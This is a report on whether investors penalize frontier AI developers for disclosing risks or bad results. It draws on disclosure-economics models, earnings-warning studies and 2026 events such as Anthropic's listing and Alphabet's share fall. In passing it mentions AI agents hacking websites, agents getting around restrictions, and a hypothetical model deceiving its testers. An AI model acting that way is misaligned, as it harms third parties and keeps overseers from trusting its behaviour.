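# Market penalties for candid pessimism and honest risk disclosure by frontier AI developers

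## What AI developers can disclose, and what counts as a market penalty

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (through Google), Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic spends almost all of its revenue on research and development, while Google spends at most 15%. Anthropic's leaders expect its share to fall only to 65% in the coming years. A company that spends this much of its revenue on research needs to attract investors and keep them.

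Some executives at these companies also believe that AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, very large economic damage or human extinction. An executive who believes this, or who knows that the next model will disappoint, has a reason to keep quiet if shareholders are likely to sell in response. The public would then miss some of what developers know about AI. However, talk of danger may cost a developer very little, and may even attract investors, because a technology powerful enough to end civilization can also seem valuable.

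### Two kinds of pessimism

On September 11, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it was a bad time to sell shares to the public. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) presents both remarks alongside a string of incidents in which AI agents had hacked websites. Both are, more or less openly, warnings of harm, meaning statements by a company that its technology could cause serious damage to people or society.

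Six weeks later Google told investors that searches in AI Mode, its conversational search interface, earn less for now than ordinary searches. This was a warning of shortfall, a statement that a company's technology, sales or profits will fall short of what investors expect. The next day, October 29, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6%. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) put the loss at $482 billion and called October 29 the shares' worst day since they began trading in 2004.

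Investors have reasons to react in opposite ways to warnings of a financial shortfall and warnings of harm from AI. A shortfall directly reduces shareholders' profits, while harm from AI falls mostly on other people, and shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. An investor who expects human extinction gains nothing by moving money into another company's stock. A warning of harm also implies that the product is powerful. The website The State of AI argues that existential risk, the risk of extinction or something close to it, was for five years an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the company apart from its rivals.

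That argument works best for the largest and vaguest harms. Smaller harms can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, all of which reduce the developer's profits. A warning about harm can also imply lower sales. If Anthropic improves its models more slowly, as Amodei proposes, it may well sell less than its investors had assumed. A fall in the share price after such a statement could reflect only lower expected sales, rather than investors' views about the danger.

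The two kinds of disclosure also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Google's revenue from a search is verifiable information because it feeds into accounts that auditors examine. A researcher's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is a subjective probability, and no later quarter's results will confirm it. Investors can dismiss such an estimate, or take it for marketing, in a way they cannot with a revenue figure.

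### What counts as a market penalty

A market penalty is the loss of share value, or the higher cost of capital, that the act of disclosing bad news causes beyond the effect the news would have had however it came out. When a company gives bad news and its shares fall, most of the fall may have nothing to do with candor, because investors would have learned that the company was worth less than they thought whoever told them.

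Take a developer whose shares trade at $100. It announces that its next model will arrive a year late, and the shares drop to $90 on a day when the rest of the market does not move. Now suppose instead that the company had kept quiet and a newspaper had printed the same facts on the same day, in equal detail and from a source that investors trusted just as much. The shares would have dropped to $93. (All these numbers are invented.) Writing *P* for the price before the news, *D* for the price after the company discloses it and *N* for the price had the news come out some other way, the fall divides like this:

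*P* − *D* = (*P* − *N*) + (*N* − *D*)

10 = 7 + 3

The 7 points are the cost of the delay. The 3 points are the market penalty.

Those 3 points could arise because investors suspect that executives who admit to one delay know of others, expect lawsuits that quote the announcement, or lose confidence in the managers who made it. The difference can also be negative. If the newspaper story had sent the shares to $88 because readers concluded that management had been hiding the delay, *N* − *D* would be −2, and the company would have gained $2 a share by disclosing the delay first.

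Researchers also have to remove the effect of movements in the whole market. If the market had fallen 2% that day, a 10% drop in the share would overstate the response to the announcement. They therefore use the abnormal return, which is a share's return minus the return predicted from the market's movement. For a share that normally moves one for one with the market, the abnormal return here would be −8%.

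Nobody ever observes *N*, which makes Alphabet's 12.6% fall hard to interpret. The market as a whole does not explain the fall, since four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). But the remark about AI Mode came with weak results, which Alphabet had to report anyway. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share where analysts had expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026), and Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) attributed the fall to disappointing revenue and advertising sales. Some of the fall was due to those results and some to the news about AI Mode, and the act of speaking may have added nothing. Tom Davenport, a Babson College professor whom Marketplace interviewed, thought the fall was an overreaction.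 Even if he is right, the overreaction was not necessarily a penalty for candor, since investors might have overreacted just as much to the same facts in a newspaper.

*N* is even harder to imagine for a warning of harm. Investors eventually learn that a model is late because it doesn't appear, but a chief executive's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe can become public in few ways unless the executive discloses it, perhaps through a leaked memo or court testimony. If the executive has voiced the same fear for years, the price presumably already reflects it, so repeating it should not move the price.

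The penalty is also smaller than the loss a manager hopes to avoid by staying silent. If news of the delay never gets out, the company avoids the full 10-point loss, not just the 3-point penalty. A company may therefore have a motive to hide bad news even where investors impose no penalty for disclosing it.

### Where developers speak, and who answers for it

AI developers communicate publicly through both documents that lawyers draft line by line and posts that an employee writes in a minute. Much of this is voluntary disclosure, which no rule requires. The consequences under US securities law vary greatly by channel.

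The strictest rules cover the prospectus, or Form S-1, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gives to buyers when it first sells shares to the public. If it contains a false statement about something material, meaning important enough for a reasonable investor to take into account, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For most other statements, investors must rely on the general rule against fraud and prove that the speaker lied or was reckless about the truth.

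| Channel | What investors find there | Who is answerable to them |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | The business, its accounts and its risk factors (passages on what could make the investment lose value) | The company, even for an honest mistake; also the officers who sign, every director and the banks that sell the shares, unless they can show that they took reasonable care |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Yearly accounts and updated risk factors | The company, and the chief executive and finance chief, who certify the report personally; fraud claims require proof of intent or recklessness |
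| Earnings call | Quarterly results, guidance (the company's own forecasts) and answers to analysts | The company and the executive who speaks, under the fraud rule |
| Safety report | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards | The company, under the fraud rule, if a falsehood would mislead investors |
| Interview or executive's essay | Opinions, plans, fears | The executive, and usually the company, under the fraud rule |
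| Staff post | The employee's own view | Usually the employee alone, unless the company directed or adopted the post |

California also oversees safety reports. Its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek fines from large developers.

The disclosure channels depend on one another. At the start of its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Alphabet (2026) told listeners that some statements on the call might be forward-looking, referred them to the risk factors in its written reports, and accepted no duty to update anything. An executive can therefore sound optimistic on a call while the company's warnings appear in a document that few listeners will read.

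Informal statements about risk can also conflict with formal disclosures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. The State of AI pointed out that the same company would shortly have to describe its risks in a filing that its officers and directors sign and four of the world's largest banks underwrite. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) drafted mock risk factors, one of which offered no guarantee against the collapse of civilization. A post takes a minute to write, but the same sentence in a prospectus exposes the whole board to lawsuits if it is wrong, and leaving it out does too if a court finds it material.

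An executive who says little in the months around a share sale may be following a lawyer's instructions rather than watching the share price, because US law restricts how a company may promote its shares before offering them. When Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus, it used a rule that permits only a bare notice and said the announcement was not an offer to sell securities. The restriction still leaves room for a good deal of candor, as Amodei showed by calling for a slowdown between that draft and the listing.

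### Which developers face public shareholders

As of December 2026, five of the six companies have shares that anyone can buy.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, with trading on the Nasdaq to begin on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the sale passed SpaceX's as the largest initial public offering ever, and that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. Nearly all of Anthropic's value comes from its AI models, so a statement about those models can affect the whole share price. As an example of the pressure that might follow, SAN described OpenAI releasing a stronger chatbot, analysts deciding that Anthropic is slow and too safe, and the next earnings call turning hostile.

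Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might discount the stock for that reason. Such a discount would not count as a market penalty here, because it would stem from the company's charter regardless of what its executives said.

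SpaceX, xAI's owner, listed in June 2026 and raised $85 billion. Its shares jumped, taking its valuation to $1.8 trillion, and then tumbled. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been public for many years. All four have large businesses besides AI models, which should soften the effect of any single statement about AI, though October 29 showed that those businesses give Alphabet little protection when the statement concerns search.

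OpenAI, which is still private, confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The filing gives it the option to list once the SEC finishes its review. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the meetings where managers pitch the shares to investors. OpenAI can therefore withhold its risk factors from the public until shortly before it sells shares. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

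Altman gave safety as the reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026, and that may be the true reason. But Ma also points to a June *New York Times* report that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay, largely because of what had happened to SpaceX's shares. A developer can sincerely warn of harm and also use the warning to explain a decision because it sounds better than another reason.

Investors can penalize a privately owned developer by declining to join a funding round, committing less, insisting on a lower valuation or demanding better terms. In September 2026 OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it was seeking about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation makes capital more expensive, because OpenAI must give up about 12% more equity for each dollar it raises. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors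 pull back* (Dina, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks sold off. Neither Dina nor EconoTimes connects the cut with Altman's remarks about safety, so the episode shows how investors can penalize a private developer, but not that they penalized OpenAI for candor.

Market penalties are harder to detect for private companies than for listed ones. A private company has no public share price to fall when investors lose confidence, and a fund that declines to invest does not have to explain why. Private companies also have more freedom to share information selectively. A listed company in the United States generally may not give material information to favored investors before the rest of the market, but OpenAI, which is private, can brief a large backer in confidence. Its investors may therefore know things about its risks that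 the public does not.

### From share price to silence

The claim that markets make AI developers understate their risks depends on three others: that investors mark a company down for speaking candidly by more than the news alone would justify, that its managers care enough about the share price to let it influence what they say, and that they therefore understate their technology's dangers or disappointing results. Any of these can fail. Investors may ignore warnings of harm, or pay more for a company that issues them. A founder with secure voting control may be able to tolerate a year of poor share performance. Managers who would prefer to say nothing may have a legal duty to disclose, or their employees may post the warning themselves.

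## Why a manager who fears a price fall may stay silent

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a company will voluntarily disclose bad news. They first found that, under certain conditions, investors assume the worst about a silent company, so nearly every manager does better by disclosing. In later models that relax those conditions, several kinds of manager stay silent.

### Why silence should fail

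*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may not lie but may use a vague label or none. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller can foresee these conclusions and therefore prints the true number.

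Shares work the same way. Suppose each company's shares are worth between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and only its manager knows the figure. If all managers kept silent, investors would pay the average, $50. Managers whose shares were worth more than $50 would then disclose, leaving only shares worth $0 to $50 in the silent group. Investors would now pay $25 for a silent company's shares, so managers whose shares were worth more than $25 would disclose too. In this process, which economists call unraveling, the price of a silent company's shares keeps halving until only the manager of a worthless company has no reason to disclose.

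Milgrom (1981) proved the result in *Good News and Bad News* without going through the rounds. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can always reveal all of them, so he gives a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the truth. But rational buyers' estimates are right on average. If they are also never too low, they can't be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by being vague.

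The argument holds only if disclosure is free, the facts are verifiable, and investors both know that the manager has information and draw the right conclusion when none is disclosed. Milgrom pointed out that his proof even assumes that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know," but nobody can check whether a research laboratory has done so.

In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favorable items. The buyer therefore assumes that the omitted items are no better than the worst one reported. An AI developer that runs hundreds of tests on a model and includes ten in the launch announcement also chooses which results to report, so readers have the same reason to suspect that the rest are no better than the worst of the ten.

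Actual investors may be less suspicious than that. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a market in which share prices do not fully reflect what silence implies. Silence then lowers the company's share price less than it should, so managers disclose less.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from Smith's Stanford course notes, gives a simplified version that needs only a line of algebra when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

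Call the cost *c*. A manager whose company is worth *v* ends up with *v* − *c* after disclosing. A manager who stays silent gets the average value of all the silent companies. If every company below some threshold *T* is silent, that average is *T*/2. The manager exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2

*T* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent and trade at 0.1. A company worth 0.15 therefore sells for less than it is worth, but its manager stays silent because disclosure would leave the company worth only 0.05. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company discloses anything.

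The cost *c* covers only losses beyond the fall in price that the news itself causes, which *v* already includes. Giving useful information to a rival is one such loss, and a market penalty is another. In the invented case of the delayed AI model, the penalty was $3 on a $100 share. If the share could have been worth anything from $0 to $100, a $3 penalty would silence companies whose shares are worth less than $6. This holds even though the penalty falls only on bad news, since a company near that threshold has bad news to give.

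A small penalty therefore silences only the few companies with the worst news. Investors still price these companies correctly on average, because they know that a silent company is worth between $0 and $6 and pay $3. But they can't tell a company whose model is late from one whose model has started to deceive its testers, and a correct average price doesn't help members of the public who need to know which problem a company has.

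Smith also shows that disclosure in this model never changes the share price on average, because companies with good news gain by speaking what companies with bad news lose. Shareholders therefore gain nothing on average from the cost of disclosing, and would be better off if the company could bind itself never to disclose. A blanket policy of not commenting on incidents may thus serve them better than letting a manager decide case by case.

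### When investors doubt that the manager knows anything

Managers withhold plenty of information that is useless to rivals and costs nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives annual earnings forecasts as an example. One of his explanations is that investors can't be sure the manager has anything to disclose. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing too.

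Let *p* be the chance that the manager is informed. Uninformed managers are always silent, and their companies are worth 0.5 on average. Informed managers are silent if their companies are worth less than *T*, and those companies are worth *T*/2 on average. Investors can't separate the two groups, so they pay a weighted average for any silent company:

Price of silence = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pT* × *T*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

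At the threshold this price must equal *T*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is the threshold:

*pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0

*T* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Chance that the manager is informed | Informed managers stay silent below | Share of all companies that hide news | Share of silent companies that hide news |
|---|---|---|---|
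| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |

The more likely investors think it is that a manager has news, the harder it is for a manager who has news to hide it. But more managers then have news to hide, so the share of companies hiding news rises at first, peaking at 25% when the chance that a manager has news is 75%. Even when that chance is 90%, managers hide roughly the worst quarter of what they learn.

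The model fits some kinds of news better than others. Smith wonders how a firm could lack worthwhile information about its own earnings, and thinks Dye's approach is better suited to drug trials, because outsiders can't predict when their results will arrive. The same is true of training runs and safety tests of AI models. Investors know that a developer has sales figures, but they often don't know whether it has finished training its next model, or whether anyone has tested that model for a particular danger.

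### Waiting for someone else's bad news

In Dye's model, the manager makes a single decision. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) lets the manager choose when to speak, in a market that will also receive public news about the industry. A manager can't take a disclosure back, so even one with mildly good news has a reason to wait, in case good public news lifts the share price further.

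Bad public news can prompt a silent manager to disclose. A manager whose company is worth 0.35 will wait while silent companies trade at 0.41, because speaking would lower the price. If a large competitor then reports a disaster and silent companies fall to 0.30, the same facts are better than investors expect, and the manager publishes them at once. Bad news from many companies therefore comes out together, while good industry news doesn't trigger a similar rush to disclose.

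The effect depends on managers already withholding news. Acharya and colleagues show that if the industry news arrives before managers learn anything, it does not change how likely they are to disclose. Bad industry news makes managers willing to disclose worse news, but it also makes each company's own news likely to be worse, and the two effects cancel exactly. In Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), DeMarzo gave a more everyday reason for waiting: in a bad economy, everyone expects bad announcements, and a company can blame its troubles on events outside its control.

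The timing of Altman's and Amodei's warnings in September 2026, amid the hacking incidents, doesn't by itself show whether they had been waiting for a convenient moment or were newly alarmed by the incidents. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) suggests looking at what managers publish after investors learn of bad news by themselves. If the information shows that matters are less bad than investors feared, the managers probably had it all along. For example, a developer that answered a rival's accident with reassuring test results from six months earlier would reveal that it had withheld them.

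### When silence can lead to a lawsuit

So far, the only penalty for silence has been investors' suspicion. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, add the risk that the truth comes out and someone sues. In their model, a company is in either a good or a bad state, and only the manager sees it change. While the state is bad, outside news exposes it at some rate *μ*, and a manager who has concealed it then faces an expected penalty *θ*. Hiding bad news therefore costs *μθ* per period on average. With a 10% chance of exposure a year and an expected penalty of $3 billion, that is about $300 million a year.

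Real penalties can be that large. GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion and plead guilty in a case that included its failure to report data on the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four of its employees had told the government about internal studies the company had concealed. Toyota paid $1.2 billion over its handling of cars that accelerated without warning.

Even a large penalty cannot force out all bad news immediately, as Marinovic and Varas explain. If investors believed that every company in trouble would disclose the trouble at once, they would treat silence as proof of health and bid up the shares of silent companies. A company in trouble could then get the higher price by saying nothing. In equilibrium, the share price of a silent company drifts down to a certain level, after which managers with bad news disclose it at random moments. The price stays flat until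 one of them does.

Litigation risk also discourages companies from announcing good news. In the model, such announcements are costly, and a healthy company can avoid that cost once investors see silence as mildly favorable. Silence is therefore less worrying from a developer that faces serious legal risk than from one that faces none.

The deterrent depends on *μ*, the rate at which outsiders find things out. When Marinovic and Varas add a whistle-blower who must pay to investigate and earns a reward for proving concealment, some concealment survives however large the penalty, because the whistle-blower would stop looking if nobody hid anything. For AI developers, the chance of exposure is high when an agent breaks into someone else's website, because the victim keeps records too. It is much lower when a model misbehaves inside the company's own systems, and close to zero for an opinion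 that an executive has never written down.

The penalty also falls only on a manager who knew the bad news. In Dye's model, managers always want to be informed because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. If a court punishes withholding, knowing the results becomes risky, and a developer may respond by not running the test.

### Why today's price matters

Most managers care about the current share price, not only about what the company will be worth in ten years, so they have a reason to conceal information that would lower the price. Their pay often comes partly in shares that they hope to sell, and they may have left the company by the time its long-run value becomes clear. An AI developer also pays its researchers in shares, so a falling price makes it harder to recruit them and keep them from leaving for a rival. If the company sells new shares, a lower price also means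 it raises less money from each one.

The last of these can turn a brief fall into a lasting loss. Suppose a candid warning had lowered OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by 3% while it was raising its $20 billion in October 2026. For the same money, the new investors would have received an extra 0.05% or so of the company, worth about $600 million. Existing shareholders would not have got that stake back, even if the valuation had recovered a month later. A company that doesn't need to sell shares can wait for the price to recover.

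Contracts for computing power show how much outside money the developers need. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, while he expected the company's annualized revenue to reach just over $20 billion by December. Also in November, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Until sales grow enough to cover such sums, investors and lenders have to make up the difference. Besides a lower share price, a developer in this position fears that investors will withdraw, which may leave it unable to pay for computing it has already ordered.

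Concern for the current share price can distort managers' behavior even if nobody is deceived. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) models managers who give up good investments to raise this year's earnings. Investors expect this and discount the reported earnings accordingly. Managers keep doing it because investors would apply the same discount to a manager who had stopped inflating earnings.

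A candid AI executive could face a similar problem. If investors assume that every developer promises its next model three months too early, they will expect the model in September when a developer honestly says June. To make them expect June, the executive has to say March. Each company might prefer that all of them gave honest dates, but no company can bring that about alone.

### Why some managers volunteer bad news

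Managers announce bad news more often than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who fitted models of voluntary disclosure to data and could not reproduce the number of bad forecasts that companies issue. One possible reason is that managers fear lawsuits. Another is that investors may be more willing to believe a manager's good news later if the manager admits to bad news today.

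Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2012), in *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment*, offer an explanation for companies that need capital. In their model, investors decide how much money to put into a project, and the right amount depends on the project's quality *x*, which the manager may know. If the manager stays silent, investors assume some quality *m* and invest accordingly. If *x* is lower than *m*, silence keeps the share price up but leads investors to put too much money into the project, which hurts a manager who also has a stake in the company's long-term value.

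The waste grows with the square of the gap between *m* and *x*. Hiding a small disappointment wastes very little, while hiding a disaster means watching investors pour money into it. If the manager puts a weight *a* on today's price and 1 − *a* on long-term value, the assumptions of Kumar and colleagues imply that the manager stays silent only when:

(1 − 2*a*)*m* < *x* < *m*

A manager who puts a quarter of the weight on today's price (*a* = 0.25) hides anything between half of *m* and *m* but discloses anything better or worse. Once that weight reaches one half, the manager hides everything below *m*, as in Dye's model.

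A founder with a large long-term stake might therefore tell investors that a research program has failed but keep quiet about one that is running late. Kumar and colleagues also predict that managers will be less candid about bad news in good times, and in emerging technologies, where a manager's private knowledge may have less effect on how much investors commit. An AI boom fits both conditions fairly well.

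None of this helps much with warnings of harm. The founder speaks up because the company would otherwise waste its own money. If a dangerous model is profitable and the damage would fall on strangers, investors who don't know about the danger have not misallocated money from the company's point of view.

### What a developer would do with an incident log

A developer might keep a log of every time one of its AI agents got around a restriction, with the date and the commands the agent ran, so that an outside engineer could check each entry. If Grossman's conditions held, developers would publish their logs in full, and investors would assume the worst of any developer that did not.

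If disclosure had a cost, the developer would withhold the most serious entries. Some of these would show attackers a method that works, and some would show competitors how the system is built. The developer could truthfully give either reason for withholding an entry that would also have hurt the share price, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the stated reason or the share price had decided the matter.

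A developer has still more room to stay silent when investors doubt what it knows. Few outsiders can tell how closely a company watches its own agents, so an empty log could mean that the agents behaved well or that nobody was looking. If investors think there is a 75% chance that the company was looking, then under Dye's formula it conceals the worst third of what it finds.

The models of timing and litigation suggest that a manager would disclose an incident fairly soon if it damaged another company's systems, because the victim might report it first. They also suggest that the manager could hold back an incident contained within the company until a rival had a worse one. The manager could likewise hold back news of a late or disappointing model, but only until the delay became obvious to customers.

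### Why a probability of extinction is different

Investors can't check an executive's estimate of the chance of extinction against any record. Grossman contrasted a doctor's class standing, which a patient can look up, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." The estimate is like the boast, because investors who hear 2% can't show that the executive privately believes 20%. The executive can therefore give any number without fear of being caught.

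Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker can make it freely and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can still convey some information, but only roughly, in effect by dividing the possible truths into ranges and revealing which range the truth falls in.

In a standard worked example, the danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants listeners to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth. Listeners would not believe a precise figure, because they would expect the speaker to understate it. The speaker can convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If the speaker wanted them to believe a figure at least 0.25 below the truth, the speaker could convey nothing. A speaker and a listener who want the same thing can communicate perfectly,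 according to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture.

An executive who cares only about the share price is the least able to communicate with investors. If a low estimate of risk raised the price, every such executive would give one, whatever they believed, and investors would learn to ignore it. Investors would also learn to ignore high estimates if alarm attracted money. And if they can't agree on the direction of the bias, they can't correct for it.

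This weakens the case that fear of a price fall stops executives from warning about extinction. A warning that investors ignore doesn't move the share price, so the executive faces no market penalty for giving it. A warning can lower the price only if investors believe it, perhaps because they think the executive cares about the danger as well as the shares. An executive they consider sincere therefore has more to lose by speaking than one they think is just promoting the shares.

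Grossman proposed that when nobody can verify a product's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against a later event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could likewise promise to pay for damage that its agents do to other people's computers, and refusing to promise this would suggest that it thinks the risk is high. A warranty against extinction wouldn't work, because nobody would be alive to claim the payment.

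*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats fully verifiable information and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, and most of what developers say falls between them. A forecast that a model will arrive by June can be checked in June, whereas a probability of extinction can never be checked. But much of the evidence behind that probability can be checked now, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, the number of people assigned to safety research, or a dated memo in which the executive gave colleagues a different probability. An executive worried about the share price could talk freely about extinction in interviews while keeping the test results private, because investors could verify only the test results.

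## What happened to companies that warned of bad results

An earnings warning is a company's announcement that its coming results will fall short of what investors expect. American companies have issued thousands of them. The results follow within weeks or months, so researchers can measure the shortfall and compare companies that warned with companies that had a similar shortfall but did not warn.

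### How far the shares fall

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) examined the earnings-related disclosures of 93 randomly chosen Nasdaq companies between 1981 and 1990. On average, a company made one voluntary disclosure for every ten quarterly reports. Managers with good news tended to give a figure or range for the full year's earnings per share, while those with bad news tended to describe the current quarter in words. Stock prices moved more after the bad news. But because the two groups made different kinds of statements, the comparison can't show that investors punish pessimism itself.

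Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) found that share prices fell by an average of 9.96% after a company forecast earnings below expectations and rose by an average of only 1.93% after a forecast above them, according to Rees and Twedt (2010) in *The stock price effects from downward earnings guidance versus beating analysts’ forecasts*. Bulkley and Herrerias, in *Stock Returns Following Profit Warnings*, put the average fall at about 17% in the first two days after a profit warning.

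The size of the fall also depended on the economy. IR Impact's *Bring on the profit warnings* (2017) described research by a team under Dayanandan, who found an abnormal return of −14% on the day of a warning during an economic expansion and −10.7% during a contraction. The falls were largest late in an expansion, after a long run of good times had made investors optimistic. The team also attributed about a tenth of domestic competitors' negative abnormal returns to the warning.

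All these figures cover the whole fall, *P* − *D* in the notation used earlier, and not just the market penalty.

### Do managers hold bad news back?

If a manager publishes good news at once and saves up bad news, the bad news will be larger when it comes out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company learns something every month that raises or lowers the value of its shares by $1 each. Its manager announces good news immediately, and the share price rises by $1. The manager withholds bad news, hoping that later good news will offset it, and discloses it only when the hidden losses reach $5 a share. Investors then see many small rises and a few large falls, even though each piece of news, good or bad, was worth $1 a share.

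Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) found in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* that share prices fell more on bad-news disclosures than they rose on good-news ones. They concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

However, the same pattern could appear even if managers never delayed bad news. A manager who fears a lawsuit has a reason to announce large disappointments early and leave small ones for the quarterly report, but no such reason to sort good news by size. The average bad-news announcement would then be larger than the average good-news one. Investors may also give more weight to a bad forecast than to an equally large good one. *Earnings Warnings and CEO Welfare* (Wang, Darrough and Shi, 2016) cites earlier research that found good forecasts less credible, presumably because managers have more to gain by exaggerating good news. We can't tell from the size of the price moves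 which explanation is right.

Other evidence makes it more plausible that managers withhold bad news. In *Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness*, Roychowdhury and Sletten reasoned that if managers do this, the compulsory quarterly report should contain a larger share of the quarter's news in bad quarters than in good ones, and they found that it did. The difference was greater where managers had not volunteered the news, and where they sold more of their company's stock than they bought.

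Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, tried to detect hidden bad news directly. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so unusually heavy short selling may mean that a company has bad news it hasn't published. The researchers used "residual short interest", the amount of short selling beyond what they would expect for the company, as a stand-in for what its manager knew. Companies with higher residual short interest disclosed less bad news. The tendency to withhold was weaker in companies with a high risk of lawsuits and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. The measure is imperfect because short sellers can be wrong, or can know things that the manager does not.

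A manager can hide a problem for months and still announce it two weeks before the quarterly report would expose it. These findings can therefore be consistent with *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Kasznik and Lev, 1995), although the two seem to conflict. That paper found that managers were more likely to say something before a large disappointment than before a large pleasant surprise. In Rees and Twedt's sample, too, 63% of managers' quarterly forecasts were below what analysts expected.

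Such delay seems risky. IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) reported on a working paper by Donelson, McGinnis and others, who found that companies that waited until the last few weeks of a quarter to warn were 45 times more likely to face shareholder lawsuits than companies that warned in the first few weeks. Donelson conceded that the researchers could not observe when each company got the bad news. Some companies that warned late may have done so as soon as they knew.

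### Did the warning itself cost anything?

Studies of earnings warnings use companies that stayed silent to estimate *N*, what the share price would have been if the news had come out some other way. If two similar companies miss expectations by the same amount and only one of them warned, the difference between their returns up to the day after both have reported should be the cost of warning.

Kasznik and Lev studied companies whose earnings differed from expectations by more than 1% of the share price, and collected every disclosure they made in the 60 days before the results. Half the companies said nothing, and fewer than 10% published a numerical forecast of earnings or sales. Counting the share price reactions to both the warning and the results, companies that warned did worse than comparable companies that kept quiet.

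Yet Kasznik and Lev also found that managers tended to warn about permanent disappointments and stay silent about temporary ones. Suppose two companies each miss by five cents a share, one because a storm closed a factory for a week and the other because its largest customer has left for good. The second is worth less, and its manager is more likely to warn. A researcher who matches the two on this quarter's earnings will mistake the fall in value from losing the customer for a penalty on candor.

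Tucker (2007), in *Is openness penalized?*, tried to remove this bias with a two-step Heckman selection model. The first step estimates how likely each company was to warn, from traits such as its size, the volatility of its earnings and how often it had issued forecasts. A company that warned despite traits that made a warning unlikely probably had some reason that the data don't show. The second step treats that unexplained part of the decision as a measure of other bad news.

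Tucker found that companies that warned had more of this other bad news. After she allowed for it, their returns were still lower than silent companies' returns up to five days after the results, but three months later the two groups' returns were similar. She concluded that investors do not ultimately penalize openness.

Her correction depends on how well its first step predicts which companies warned, and by a common measure of fit that step explained only about 9% of the variation. A similar model that Wang and colleagues used on a later sample fit no better. Most of what leads managers to warn is therefore missing from the data and has to be inferred.

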